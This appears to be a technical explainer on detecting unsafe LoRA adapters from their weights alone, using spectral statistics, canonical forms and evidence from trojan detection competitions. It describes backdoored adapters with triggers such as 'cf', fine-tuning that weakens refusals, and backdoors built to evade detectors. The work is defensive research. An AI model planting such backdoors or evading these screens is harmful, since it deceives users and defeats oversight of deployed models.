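# Checking Personalized LoRA Adapters for Unsafe Changes from Their Weights

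## Adapters, weight differences and the changes a check looks for

A large language model is a program whose behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the program predicts text well. Most of the weights are stored in rectangular tables called matrices, and the model turns a prompt into an answer largely by multiplying lists of numbers by these matrices, layer after layer. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to adapt it to a task, a writing style or one person's preferences. A company that fine-tunes a model separately for each customer will have many slightly different models, any of which may have learned unsafe behavior. One way to check for this is to examine how fine-tuning changed the weights.

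Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each customized copy takes up as much storage as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a much cheaper method, which Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, call the de facto standard for economical fine-tuning. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the weights of the original model (the base model) fixed. Next to a weight matrix W it trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their scaled product to W:

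W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, with r far smaller than d or k. The constant α sets the scale of the change. The added term is the weight difference ΔW, which is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights. A LoRA adapter doesn't require this subtraction because its file already contains B and A, and usually nothing else important. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapted model is initially identical to the base model, and ΔW starts at zero and changes only through fine-tuning.

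The number r is the rank. Multiplying an input by A reduces it to r numbers, and multiplying those by B gives a weighted sum of B's r columns. The adapter can therefore change that layer's output along at most r independent directions, however large W is.

This is also why adapters are small. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A together hold 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072, less than 1% as many. Hu and colleagues applied LoRA at rank 4 to two matrices per layer of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and cut the file for each fine-tuned version from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred versions then need about 354 GB, including the base model, instead of 35 TB for full copies. Adapters in common use are larger. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) surveyed 7,051 public adapters for seven popular base models and found a median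 rank of 16. For base models with 8 billion weights, the median file was 160 MiB. Three quarters of the adapters change all seven of the main matrices in each layer, so one adapter usually defines a couple of hundred separate ΔWs.

### Splitting a matrix into strengths and directions

Singular value decomposition is the standard tool for analyzing a ΔW. It splits any matrix into a sum of simple components, each with an input direction (the right singular vector), an output direction (the left singular vector) and a strength (the singular value). A component's output is its output direction multiplied by its strength and by how far the input points along its input direction. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions.

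Take the matrix with rows (6, −4) and (8, 3). It turns the input (1, 0) into (6, 8), which has length 10, and the input (0, 1) into (−4, 3), which has length 5 and happens to be at right angles to (6, 8). So there are two components:

- strength 10, from input direction (1, 0) to output direction (0.6, 0.8)
- strength 5, from input direction (0, 1) to output direction (−0.8, 0.6)

(The input directions line up with the axes in this example, which is rare. Usually a computer has to find them.) Dropping the weaker component leaves a rank-one matrix with rows (6, 0) and (8, 0), which keeps 80% of the original's squared size, 100 out of 125. The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, so a rank-16 adapter has at most 16 components per matrix to look at, even when the matrix has thousands of rows.

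### Personal adapters

A personal adapter is a LoRA adapter trained on one user's data or feedback. In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argued that every user should have one. For each task in a personalization benchmark, they picked the 100 users with the longest histories and trained an adapter for each user on data such as past movie tags, product ratings and headlines. The adapters all used the same 7-billion-weight base model and improved on the unpersonalized model on all seven tasks. A more everyday example is the system in *Small Is Enough* (2026), which rewrites AI-edited text back into the user's own style and stores one adapter for each person.

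Storage is no obstacle to doing this at scale. The private adapter compared in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) has 4.19 million numbers per user, and adapters for 1,024 users take up 8.60 GB. A million users would need between 8 and 9 TB, which fits on a few hard drives. Serving them is feasible too, because one copy of the base model can stay in memory while adapters are loaded and unloaded. In *MinT* (2026), the company Mind Lab built a catalog of a million adapter versions over a shared base model and loaded only the selected ones. This was an infrastructure test, not a deployment to a million customers. The live deployments on record are smaller. Kliukovkin cites one operator with more than a thousand adapters for a single model in a single region, where the top five received over 70% of the requests. Each of the others gets little traffic, so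 a fault in one could go unnoticed for a long time. Kliukovkin reviewed 62 serving systems, and none deals with whether to admit an untrusted adapter.

Providers may not keep storing a full adapter for each user. Sui and colleagues think this is mostly wasteful. They found that 32 output directions, learned from one group of users, captured 54% to 68% of the size of the updates in other users' adapters, compared with under 1% for random directions. They propose a design in which most components are shared and each user gets only eight numbers. If providers adopt this design, there will be little user-specific weight change to inspect, and the shared parts will deserve most of the scrutiny. As long as private adapters exist, though, the overlap between them gives a checker some idea of what an ordinary one looks like.

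### Three kinds of unsafe change

**Weakened refusals.** Chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken this behavior. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe a Llama model that refuses to explain how to rob a bank. After LoRA training on 1,600 ordinary instruction-and-answer examples, it starts laying out a plan, but it still refuses if the same amount of training uses school math problems instead. In 84 of the 138 models they fine-tuned on harmless data, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

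**Specialization in harmful content or conduct.** This kind of adapter is made to produce harmful output, which appears in normal use. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, covers adapters that make image generators produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It cites earlier research showing that people trade harmful image adapters as a commodity. A language-model equivalent might be an adapter trained to write scam messages.

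A **backdoor**, or trojan, is a trained behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, describe an adapter that outputs "HACKED" whenever the prompt contains the string "cf" and otherwise behaves normally. They built 150 poisoned adapters for each of three base models, using training data in which 1% to 5% of the examples were poisoned.

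Backdoors are easy to make, but it is much less clear how often they occur outside the laboratory. Africa and colleagues examined 13,224 public image adapters with detailed training records and found 22 that combined a rare trigger word with training designed to keep the model normal when the word is absent. That combination also has innocent uses, such as teaching a model what one particular dog looks like. A competent attacker would also be unlikely to leave such training details in the file.

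These three changes probably appear differently in the weights. A harmful specialization is the purpose of the training, so it should dominate ΔW. A backdoor shares ΔW with whatever ordinary task the adapter also learned. A weakened refusal is a side effect with no training examples of its own, so ΔW may contain no separate component for it. A detector that works well on one change may therefore be useless on another, and a passing result means little unless it specifies which change the check was looking for.

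### Why not just test the behavior?

The natural way to check for weakened refusals is to send the model harmful requests and count how many it answers, but the number of models makes this difficult. Cao and colleagues used 288 harmful requests per model and had two other language models judge every answer. Doing the same for a million adapters would take 288 million answers and twice as many judgments, and the whole process would have to be repeated whenever the adapters got new training.

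When testing for backdoors, not knowing what to type is a bigger problem than cost. A model can pass any number of ordinary tests and still have a backdoor. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion possible two-token triggers. The trigger could also be a phrase or a topic. One of the triggers Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used was the innocuous phrase "Important update:".

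Privacy also limits testing. The scheme of Tan and colleagues is appealing partly because users can train their own adapters without showing the provider their history. The provider may then hold an adapter without knowing what the user normally prompts it with or what it was trained on. Some content can't be tested for at all, because generating an image to see whether an adapter produces CSAM may itself be a crime. The adapter's description is a poor substitute for testing. Africa and colleagues collected the descriptions and file records of 63,288 image adapters and found a detailed training record for only about a fifth of them. The uploader also controls what goes into the description.

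### Three grades of inspection

The remaining option is to inspect the model's internals, and methods differ in how much they require running the model.

A **weight-only screen** computes a risk score from the adapter's weights without running the model. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reduce each ΔW to five summary statistics, most of them calculated from its singular values, and feed these to a simple classifier. Africa and colleagues instead take the left singular vector of the strongest component in each ΔW, which requires no prompts or graphics processor. They reason that an adapter trained on a single subject needs a cue in the input to trigger it and a direction to add to the output when the cue is present. In the idealized case of one cue and one subject, the strongest left singular vector is exactly that direction.

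**Reading activations** means running the adapted model on generic text or random noise and recording its activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at a given layer and token. Africa and colleagues compare their screen with a method of this type for image models. The method loads each adapter into the base model, starts generating an image from random noise with an empty prompt, and records a middle layer's activations. The checker doesn't need to know a trigger or look at any images, but must load and run every adapter. Much of model diffing, which compares two models' internals to find what changed, uses activations like these.

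The most ambitious option is to train a language model to **describe in words what a weight difference does**. A description such as "this adapter gives bad medical advice when the user mentions a hospital" would be far more useful to an investigator than a risk score of 0.83, but it could be wrong even when it is fluent.

Only the weight-only screen avoids running a model, which is why it is the natural candidate for checking every adapter in a large collection.

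### Scoring a detector

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful adapter above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Suppose a detector gives two harmful adapters risk scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful adapter has the higher score in five of the six possible harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

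AUROC describes only how well the scores rank adapters. To act on the scores, someone has to choose a threshold above which an adapter is flagged. Recall is the share of harmful adapters flagged at that threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless adapters flagged. At a threshold of 0.5, the screen above has a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of one in three. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the false positive but misses one of the two harmful adapters, while the AUROC stays the same.

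The last number, prevalence, is the share of adapters in the fleet that carry the change being looked for. A better detector cannot improve it. In a test set, experimenters choose the prevalence. Half of the 100 adapters in each of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' test sets have backdoors. Real fleets will not be so evenly split, and prevalence will differ from one kind of change to another. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that weakened refusals could affect a large part of a fleet trained on ordinary conversations. Backdoors are presumably far rarer, so at a false positive rate that is tolerable when checking for weakened refusals, false alarms could far outnumber the real backdoors found.

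## Turning adapter files into comparable measurements

A weight-only screen compares adapters, so each number it computes has to measure the same thing for every adapter. Numbers computed directly from the raw files may not, because two files with entirely different values can change the model in exactly the same way, and the same file can produce a weak or strong change depending on a setting stored next to it.

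### From a file to a weight difference

The checker first has to confirm which base model the adapter belongs to, and which version. Hugging Face hosts public models and adapters, and PEFT is its library for training adapters. The *PEFT documentation* describes the common file format, in which an adapter comes with a configuration file that has fields for the base model's name and revision. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains that loading software uses the name to fetch the base model automatically, but the revision may be blank, as it is in the PEFT example.

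Mixing up base models can invalidate every later step. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared the weight statistics of 2,104 adapters for three families of base model. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. Adapters for the same family averaged 0.32, and adapters for different families averaged −0.15. The base model mattered more than whether the adapter had a backdoor. Mixing up neighboring versions of the same model is less of a problem. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on adapters for version 1.4 of the image generator Stable Diffusion and tested it on adapters for version 1.5. It did almost as well as one trained on adapters for version 1.5 (AUROC 0.892 against 0.893).

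The next step is to multiply BA by a scaling factor. Software normally uses α/r, but an option called rank-stabilized LoRA uses α/√r, according to the documentation of MindNLP, a language-model library that includes a port of PEFT. At rank 16, α/√r is four times as large as α/r, so a checker who overlooks the option will underestimate the change by a factor of four. Other options let training change bias terms or whole extra layers. A check that reads only B and A will miss these changes.

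The checker then has to match matrices across adapters, so that a number computed for the value matrix in layer 12, for example, is always compared with the number for the same matrix in other adapters. This is harder when adapters change different parts of the model. In the survey of public image adapters by Africa and colleagues, about a fifth of those with readable settings changed only feed-forward or projection layers and no attention matrices. A screen that measures only attention matrices can't check these adapters, so it shouldn't count them as passing.

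Some files contain no B and A because their owners merged the adapter into the base weights. The only way to recover ΔW is then to subtract the base. *RSRA* (2026) measured LoRA updates on three small language tasks and found that they averaged 1.2% of the size of the base matrix, so subtracting a slightly different version of the base could leave a difference that has little to do with the adapter. Rounding in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, also adds an error of roughly 0.15% of the matrix's size, or an eighth of a typical update. This error has no preferred direction, so it adds thousands of tiny singular values to the adapter's sixteen or so. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, these tiny values can add up to more than the adapter's own. Keeping only the few largest components removes most of this noise.

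Some training methods alter the base weights before training starts, which is easy to miss. OLoRA does this, according to Hugging Face, and so does PiSSA, which starts the adapter from the strongest singular components of the base matrix. The stored BA then includes part of the original model. The true difference is the final BA minus the starting BA, which can have a rank of up to 2r. A checker who measures only the stored BA will find what looks like a large, highly concentrated change even if training changed nothing.

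### Why B and A can't be compared directly

The matrix with rows (6, 0) and (8, 0) is the product of the column (6, 8) and the row (1, 0). It is also the product of (0.6, 0.8) and (10, 0), and of (−60, −80) and (−0.1, 0). At higher ranks there is much more freedom. For any invertible r by r matrix G,

BA = (BG)(G⁻¹A)

because G and its inverse cancel. G can stretch, reorder and mix the columns of B while its inverse makes the matching changes to A. Training runs end up at different factor pairs partly because A starts from random numbers. An uploader could also scramble a file deliberately with a random G, at no cost to the adapter's behavior.

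Han and colleagues measured the effect of this ambiguity by training networks to predict facial attributes, such as gray hair, from adapters that each reproduce one person's face. Three ordinary networks that received raw B and A had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.61, little better than guessing. W2T, which removes the ambiguity first, reached 0.90. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) proposed avoiding the problem with a classifier whose output can't depend on G. One such classifier, GLNet, also reached 0.90 on the face adapters.

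W2T instead converts every adapter to a canonical form, which is the same for all factor pairs with the same product. QR factorization avoids multiplying out ΔW and computing its singular value decomposition directly, which is slow for large matrices. It writes a thin matrix as a product QR, where the columns of Q are perpendicular and have length one, and R is a small square matrix.

1. Factor B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A. (Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped.)
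2. Multiply the two small matrices to get the r by r core M = R_B R_Aᵀ. Now BA = Q_B M Q_Aᵀ.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of the core, M = Û Σ V̂ᵀ.
4. The left singular vectors of BA are the columns of Q_B Û, the right ones are the columns of Q_A V̂, and the singular values are those in Σ. Multiply the singular values by the scaling factor.

The shortcut is exact because multiplying by Q_B or Q_A preserves lengths and angles, so M has the same nonzero singular values as BA. For a rank-16 adapter, the checker decomposes only a 16-by-16 matrix. In Han and colleagues' timing test, this took 0.78 milliseconds, compared with 73 milliseconds for the direct method.

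Two small ambiguities remain. Flipping the signs of both a left singular vector and its right partner leaves their product unchanged, so the checker needs a fixed rule for choosing signs. If two singular values are equal, any rotation of their directions is equally valid. Exact ties are rare, but near-ties make measurements of those directions unreliable.

### Measuring the size and shape of a change

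The spectrum of ΔW is its list of singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ. Most weight-only screens summarize it with a few standard formulas. The table shows the results for a flat spectrum, in which four singular values are similar, and a peaked one, in which one singular value dominates. The singular values in each spectrum add up to 3.4.

| Measurement | Formula | Flat: 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | Peaked: 3.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 |
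|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Frobenius norm | √(Σσᵢ²) | 1.71 | 3.01 |
| Concentration | σ₁ / Σσᵢ | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Spectral entropy | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ | 1.38 | 0.48 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | 2.94 | 1.01 |

The largest singular value and the Frobenius norm both measure the size of ΔW, but the largest singular value reflects only one component. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries of ΔW, includes every component but doesn't show how the change is divided among them. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) combines the norms of all matrices into one number for the adapter, which also discards the location of the change.

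Concentration, entropy and stable rank measure the shape of the singular value spectrum. Multiplying ΔW by 100 changes none of them, so they can't distinguish a negligible update from a drastic one. Concentration and stable rank depend heavily on σ₁, so they are poor at distinguishing spectra that differ only in their smaller singular values. Entropy uses the whole spectrum, but its maximum is ln r, which is 1.39 at rank 4 and 2.77 at rank 16. Comparing entropy across adapters of different ranks therefore requires at least dividing it by ln r.

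Kurtosis measures how much a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the squared variance, usually minus 3 so that a bell curve scores zero. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues apply it to the entries of ΔW. This can separate two updates with identical spectra, for instance if one is concentrated in a single entry and the other is spread thinly over the matrix. Entry kurtosis ignores scale and the positions of the extreme entries. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) instead applies kurtosis to the singular values, which gives another measure of the spectrum's shape. This measure depends strongly on rank. One large singular value among otherwise equal ones gives −0.67 at rank 4 and 11.1 at rank 16.

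Like kurtosis, entropy has two meanings. Some papers compute it from squared singular values, which lowers the entropy of the peaked spectrum from 0.48 to 0.05. Values from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

A peaked spectrum is not a reliable warning sign, because a narrow harmless task can easily produce one. A backdoor that links one trigger to one response is a simple change that might need only one strong component, but the same is true of an adapter that teaches the model to end every email with the user's signature. A harmful adapter can also produce a flat spectrum if it was trained on varied material.

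### Measuring direction

Singular values contain no information about what a change does. Reversing the sign of every number in ΔW leaves all the measurements above unchanged, although the reversed adapter would tend to push the model the opposite way. For example, an adapter that weakens refusals has the same singular values as its reverse, which might strengthen refusals.

In a pilot study reported in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) trained adapters on human preference data with the preferences swapped, so that some learned to favor harmful answers and others unhelpful ones. After the same number of training steps, the two kinds had identical norms, so this measure of size reflected how long training lasted but not its objective. When Paul later compared full weight differences, the main axis of variation separated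 the two objectives and did not correlate with training length. The experiments used only a handful of adapters of each kind, but the result makes sense because longer training on the same data mostly moves the weights further in the same direction.

Directional measurements use the singular vectors. Paul takes the strongest left singular vectors in each matrix and computes their cosine similarity to those of an average harmless adapter. Africa and colleagues give the leading left singular vectors directly to a classifier. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, they join the vectors from 16 matrices into a list of 12,480 numbers. Rescaling the adapter doesn't change this list, and in their tests it identified an adapter's subject better than singular values or norms did.

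The leading left singular vector doesn't capture the strength of the change, the input that activates it, or anything in the weaker components. Its sign is arbitrary, so it can't distinguish an adapter from one that makes the opposite change unless the checker also uses the right singular vector. It is also reliable only when the leading component is clearly stronger than the rest. In the flat spectrum, where the top two strengths are 1.0 and 0.9, a little extra training could swap their order and make the leading direction completely different. In the peaked spectrum, a swap would take a much larger change.

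Random initialization affects directions too. Hu and colleagues found that two training runs with different random seeds shared some of their strongest directions, while the weaker ones may have been mostly noise. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* that when LoRA starts from its usual random A and zero B, the left singular vectors generally turn more during training than the right ones. The right singular vectors therefore probably keep more of the random initialization, which is a practical reason to compare adapters by their left ones.

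### Splitting by layer, projection and head

A checker also has to decide how finely to divide the adapter before measuring it. Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which moves information between tokens using four matrices called the query, key, value and output projections. The block is divided into heads that work in parallel, each with its own rows in the query, key and value matrices. A change confined to one of 32 heads may hardly affect statistics for the whole matrix.

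Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues measure the four projections separately in a single layer, which gives 20 numbers per adapter. Pitzalis and colleagues divide the query and value updates by head. For each head, they multiply its rows of B by the full A and compute 16 statistics for the result. They also compute these statistics for the sum of each head's two updates. For Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each, this gives 49,152 numbers per adapter. That is far fewer than the full ΔWs contain, but the detector in their timing test had only 850 training adapters. With so many more measurements than examples, a classifier can easily find patterns that exist only by chance in the training set.

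### Harmless causes of unusual measurements

Any of these measurements can change for reasons unrelated to safety. The most obvious reason is the adapter's rank, which varies widely in public collections. In Africa and colleagues' survey, 47% of the image adapters with a readable rank had rank 16, 18% had rank 4 and 15% had rank 32.

The training method and learning rate (the size of each training step) change the shape of the spectrum. Liu and colleagues tracked adapters for eight Llama and Qwen models during training on math problems. With reinforcement learning, which trains a model using scores on its own answers, the spectrum became more concentrated at every learning rate. With supervised fine-tuning on example solutions, it became more concentrated at low and high learning rates but spread out at intermediate ones. A personal adapter trained by reinforcement learning on a user's ratings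 could therefore move toward the peaked spectrum even if nothing is wrong with it.

The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, has a similarly large effect. In *Uniform Spectral Growth under Factor-wise Gradient Orthogonalization in Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2026), the Muon optimizer made all the singular values of rank-8 adapters grow at nearly the same rate, so the spectrum stayed almost flat. Even the choice between harmless datasets matters. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) compared adapters trained with identical settings for the same number of steps and found that training on reference answers spread the change over more directions than training on the alternative data.

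For some variants of LoRA, BA alone doesn't give the full weight change. DoRA adjusts the magnitude and direction of the weights separately, so BA is only part of the change. AdaLoRA moves rank between matrices during training and stores an extra scaling vector, which the checker has to multiply into B or A. Even after this correction, Pitzalis and colleagues' detector tended to rank AdaLoRA adapters in the wrong order when its training set contained none (AUROC 0.26), though it worked well on DoRA adapters.

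Training settings seem to affect directions less than they affect size and shape. Africa and colleagues tried to predict rank, learning rate and optimizer from the leading left singular vectors and did no better than chance. But their settings varied only modestly, with learning rates between 0.00005 and 0.0002 and two closely related optimizers.

A provider that trains its users' adapters itself can compare them much more easily, because it can use the same rank, variant, optimizer and learning rate for everyone. The adapters then differ mainly in their random seed and in each user's data, including the amount. Someone screening uploaded adapters has to estimate the training settings from each file and compare the adapter with others that have similar settings.

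### Learned representations

A checker can train a neural network to summarize adapters instead of choosing statistics by hand. W2T (weight-to-token) turns each singular component into one token that encodes its two directions and its strength. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, then combines the tokens, first within each matrix and then across matrices, into a single list of numbers for the adapter.

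How well this works depends on what the checker wants to know. Han and colleagues trained 10,000 adapters on the same set of science questions with different settings, and W2T predicted their test accuracy with an average error of 0.32 percentage points. They also trained 20,000 adapters on one short text each and tried to identify the emotions in each text from its adapter, but the AUROC was only 0.61. The accuracy test is less relevant to safety than it looks, because the adapters had the same training data and differed mainly in their training settings. W2T may have succeeded by detecting those settings, which confound a safety check. The emotion test comes closer to measuring what an adapter learned, although most personal adapters would be trained on much more than one short text.

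Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapters as Data*, learned a representation without labels. They used 8,192 adapters from a public collection of 64,974, each of which makes an image generator reproduce one synthetic face. Their autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, turns each adapter into a code. Codes tolerate noise better than raw weights do. After random noise equal to 75% of the normal spread was added, most adapters disturbed in their raw weights produced textures instead of faces, while those disturbed in their codes still produced recognizable people. A single autoencoder could also handle both rank-1 and rank-2 adapters, though with a reconstruction error about a third higher for rank 1.

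In principle, such a network could learn what ordinary adapters look like and flag those it reconstructs badly. Grävinghoff and colleagues didn't test this, and an unusual adapter isn't necessarily a harmful one. It's also unclear from their results how much the codes help with detection. A simple linear method for finding a direction that makes a face go bald worked about equally well on the codes and on the raw weights. All the adapters had the same base model and the same kind of subject, and versions of the same face could appear in both the training and test sets, so the held-out scores are probably too high.

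## What the trojan detection competitions showed about classifying networks from weights

Once adapters have comparable measurements, a checker still has to decide which measurements suggest an unsafe change. The usual approach is to train a classifier on labeled examples. Researchers tested this on a large scale in competitions held between 2020 and 2024. The organizers trained many networks, put a backdoor in about half of them and released some with labels. Competitors used these to build detectors that estimated the probability that each unseen network had a backdoor. The networks were complete models rather than adapters, and many were tiny, but the competitions still provide a lot of evidence about when a backdoor can be detected from weights.

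### TrojAI

The largest of these efforts was TrojAI, a program of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It started in 2020, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) count 19,264 networks in more than two dozen rounds in the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. Early rounds used image classifiers with simple backdoors. For example, pasting a small colored polygon onto a picture made the classifier give the attacker's chosen answer. Later rounds covered object detection, text classification, question answering, game-playing agents and malware detection. The last rounds included language models with up to 9 billion weights.

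Competitors submitted their detectors as software, and NIST ran them on hidden networks using machines with no internet connection, so teams couldn't examine those networks by hand. NIST also kept a second hidden set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the first through repeated submissions. It found that they hadn't in the round it studied closely, although many detectors did better on the public training networks than on either hidden set.

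TrojAI at first scored teams mainly by cross-entropy, which gives a high loss to confident mistakes. Giving a clean network a 90% chance of having a backdoor produces a loss of 2.3, and giving it 99.9% produces 6.9. Always answering 50% produces 0.69, and the target in early rounds was half that. Teams spent much of their time adjusting their probabilities, and learned to avoid extreme ones even when their detectors ranked the networks well. TrojAI eventually made AUROC the main score.

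### A signature in the final layer

An early paper, *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021), worked out how a backdoor should change the final layer of an image classifier. This layer has one row of weights for each class. It computes a class's score by multiplying that row by the features that earlier layers found in the image, which in most image classifiers are never negative. During training, each image adds a multiple of its features to the row of its labeled class and subtracts multiples of them from the other rows. An ordinary row therefore gets additions only from images of its own class. But the attacker gives the target label to poisoned images of every class, so the target's row gets additions from all of them, and its average weight should be unusually high.

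To detect this, Fields and colleagues average each row, then divide the gap between the two highest averages by the range of all the averages. Suppose a network with eight classes has row averages of −0.04, −0.03, −0.02, −0.01, 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10. The gap is 0.08 and the range is 0.14, so the result is 0.57. With eight classes, anything above 0.468 is an outlier at 90% confidence, so this network probably has a backdoor that targets the last class.

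They tried this on 174 backdoored and 502 clean networks from TrojAI. With a suitable threshold, it missed 2% of the networks with polygon triggers and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. It did worse when the trigger was a photo filter applied to the whole image. According to their table of error rates, it then missed 16% at a false positive rate of 9%. (Their text gives a miss rate of 2% for about the same false positive rate, which doesn't match the table.)

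The test needs no labeled networks, except perhaps to fine-tune the threshold, and it identifies a suspect class for an investigator to examine. Poisoning usually adds training images to the target class, so the class's size might have explained its high average. Fields and colleagues ruled this out by training traffic sign classifiers in which the target was either a class with 210 images or one with 2,250. The target's row stood out both times, and no row stood out in clean networks trained on the same signs.

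This signature probably doesn't carry over to chatbots. The final layer of a language model has a row for every token in the vocabulary, and a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code has no single target row. Most LoRA adapters also don't change the final layer.

### Linear weight classification

In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether backdoored image classifiers from TrojAI have larger weights, which might be expected because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. The average weight size predicted backdoors no better than a coin flip. A classifier given the size of each weight tensor (a block of weights, such as a matrix) separately was right 64% of the time, so the separate sizes contained some information about the backdoor that the average did not.

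They then asked whether a simple weighted sum of individual weights could separate the two groups. Their method trains a separate classifier for each network architecture:

1. **Subtract the starting point.** If all the networks are fine-tuned versions of one reference network, subtract its weights from theirs.
2. **Normalize.** Divide each tensor by the standard deviation of its entries, so that the pattern of the change matters more than its size.
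3. **Sort, if necessary.** For networks trained from scratch, put the numbers in each tensor in increasing order.
4. **Choose tensors.** Fit a small classifier to each tensor and keep the 25 that do best on held-out networks. Without this step, a table of 20 million weights could crowd out a more informative tensor with only 64.
5. **Choose weights.** Measure how well each remaining weight separates the labeled networks on its own, and keep the 1,000 whose AUROC is furthest from 0.5 in either direction.
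6. **Fit a logistic regression.** This multiplies each of the 1,000 numbers by a coefficient, adds the results and converts the total to a probability. A penalty keeps the coefficients small. To set its strength, hold out a random 10% of the labeled networks 30 times and pick the value that works best on average.

Subtracting the reference network's weights before normalizing means that the normalization applies to the change in weights instead of to the original weights. Without normalization, subtraction wouldn't help, because it shifts every network by the same amount and a linear classifier can absorb that shift in its constant term. Leaving out the reference network lowered the AUROC from 0.96 to 0.90 on object detectors and from 0.97 to 0.90 on question-answering models.

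Sorting the weights removes the effect of the arbitrary order of a network's hidden units. Suppose a layer has two hidden units, one with weights (3, −1) and the other with weights (2, 5). If the units swap places and the next layer's weights swap to match, the network computes the same thing, but its flattened weights change from 3, −1, 2, 5 to 2, 5, 3, −1. Two networks trained from different random starting points are unlikely to have their units in the same order, so comparing the 500th weight of one with the 500th weight of the other is nearly meaningless. Sorting turns both lists in the example into −1, 2, 3, 5. In a sorted list, the 500th number is always the 500th smallest weight, so it can be compared across networks. However, sorting also discards the information about which units each weight connects, so the classifier can't use it.

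### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS 2022 machine learning conference, was a good test of sorting because its networks started from random weights. The organizers had also designed the backdoors to evade detection. There were four image classification tasks, each with 250 labeled networks, half of them backdoored. The labels for the official test networks were never released, so Huster and colleagues held out a tenth of the labeled networks instead. These are the AUROCs they got:

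| Images | Network | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Five-layer convolutional network | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Objects, 10 classes | ResNet18 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Objects, 100 classes | ResNet18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs | Vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |

Backdoors built to be hard to detect still left a pattern that a very simple classifier could learn. But the classifier was trained on about 225 labeled networks, including examples of the same evasive attack. A defender facing a new attack would have no labeled examples of it.

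### How weight analysis compared with other methods

TrojAI's other main strategy was trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, the software repeatedly adjusts a patch on clean pictures until the network's output changes. If a small patch works on many pictures, the network may have a backdoor. This method requires running the network many times, usually on clean sample data, but it can produce a trigger, which is much better evidence than an estimated probability that the network has a backdoor.

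The table compares AUROCs from the rounds where at least two of the three approaches have a reported score. The linear scores are for the unsorted version of Huster and colleagues' method. Reese and colleagues report the scores for the other two approaches. The "weight statistics" approach is from a team at the International Computer Science Institute, whose classifier took summary numbers of the weights, such as means, norms and singular values, as input.

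| Round | Linear classifier | Weight statistics | Best trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | – | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Fixed maze game, July 2023 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.97 | 0.95 | – |
| Randomized maze game, August 2023 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
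| Android malware, November 2023 | – | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic, February 2024 | – | 0.72 | 0.71 |

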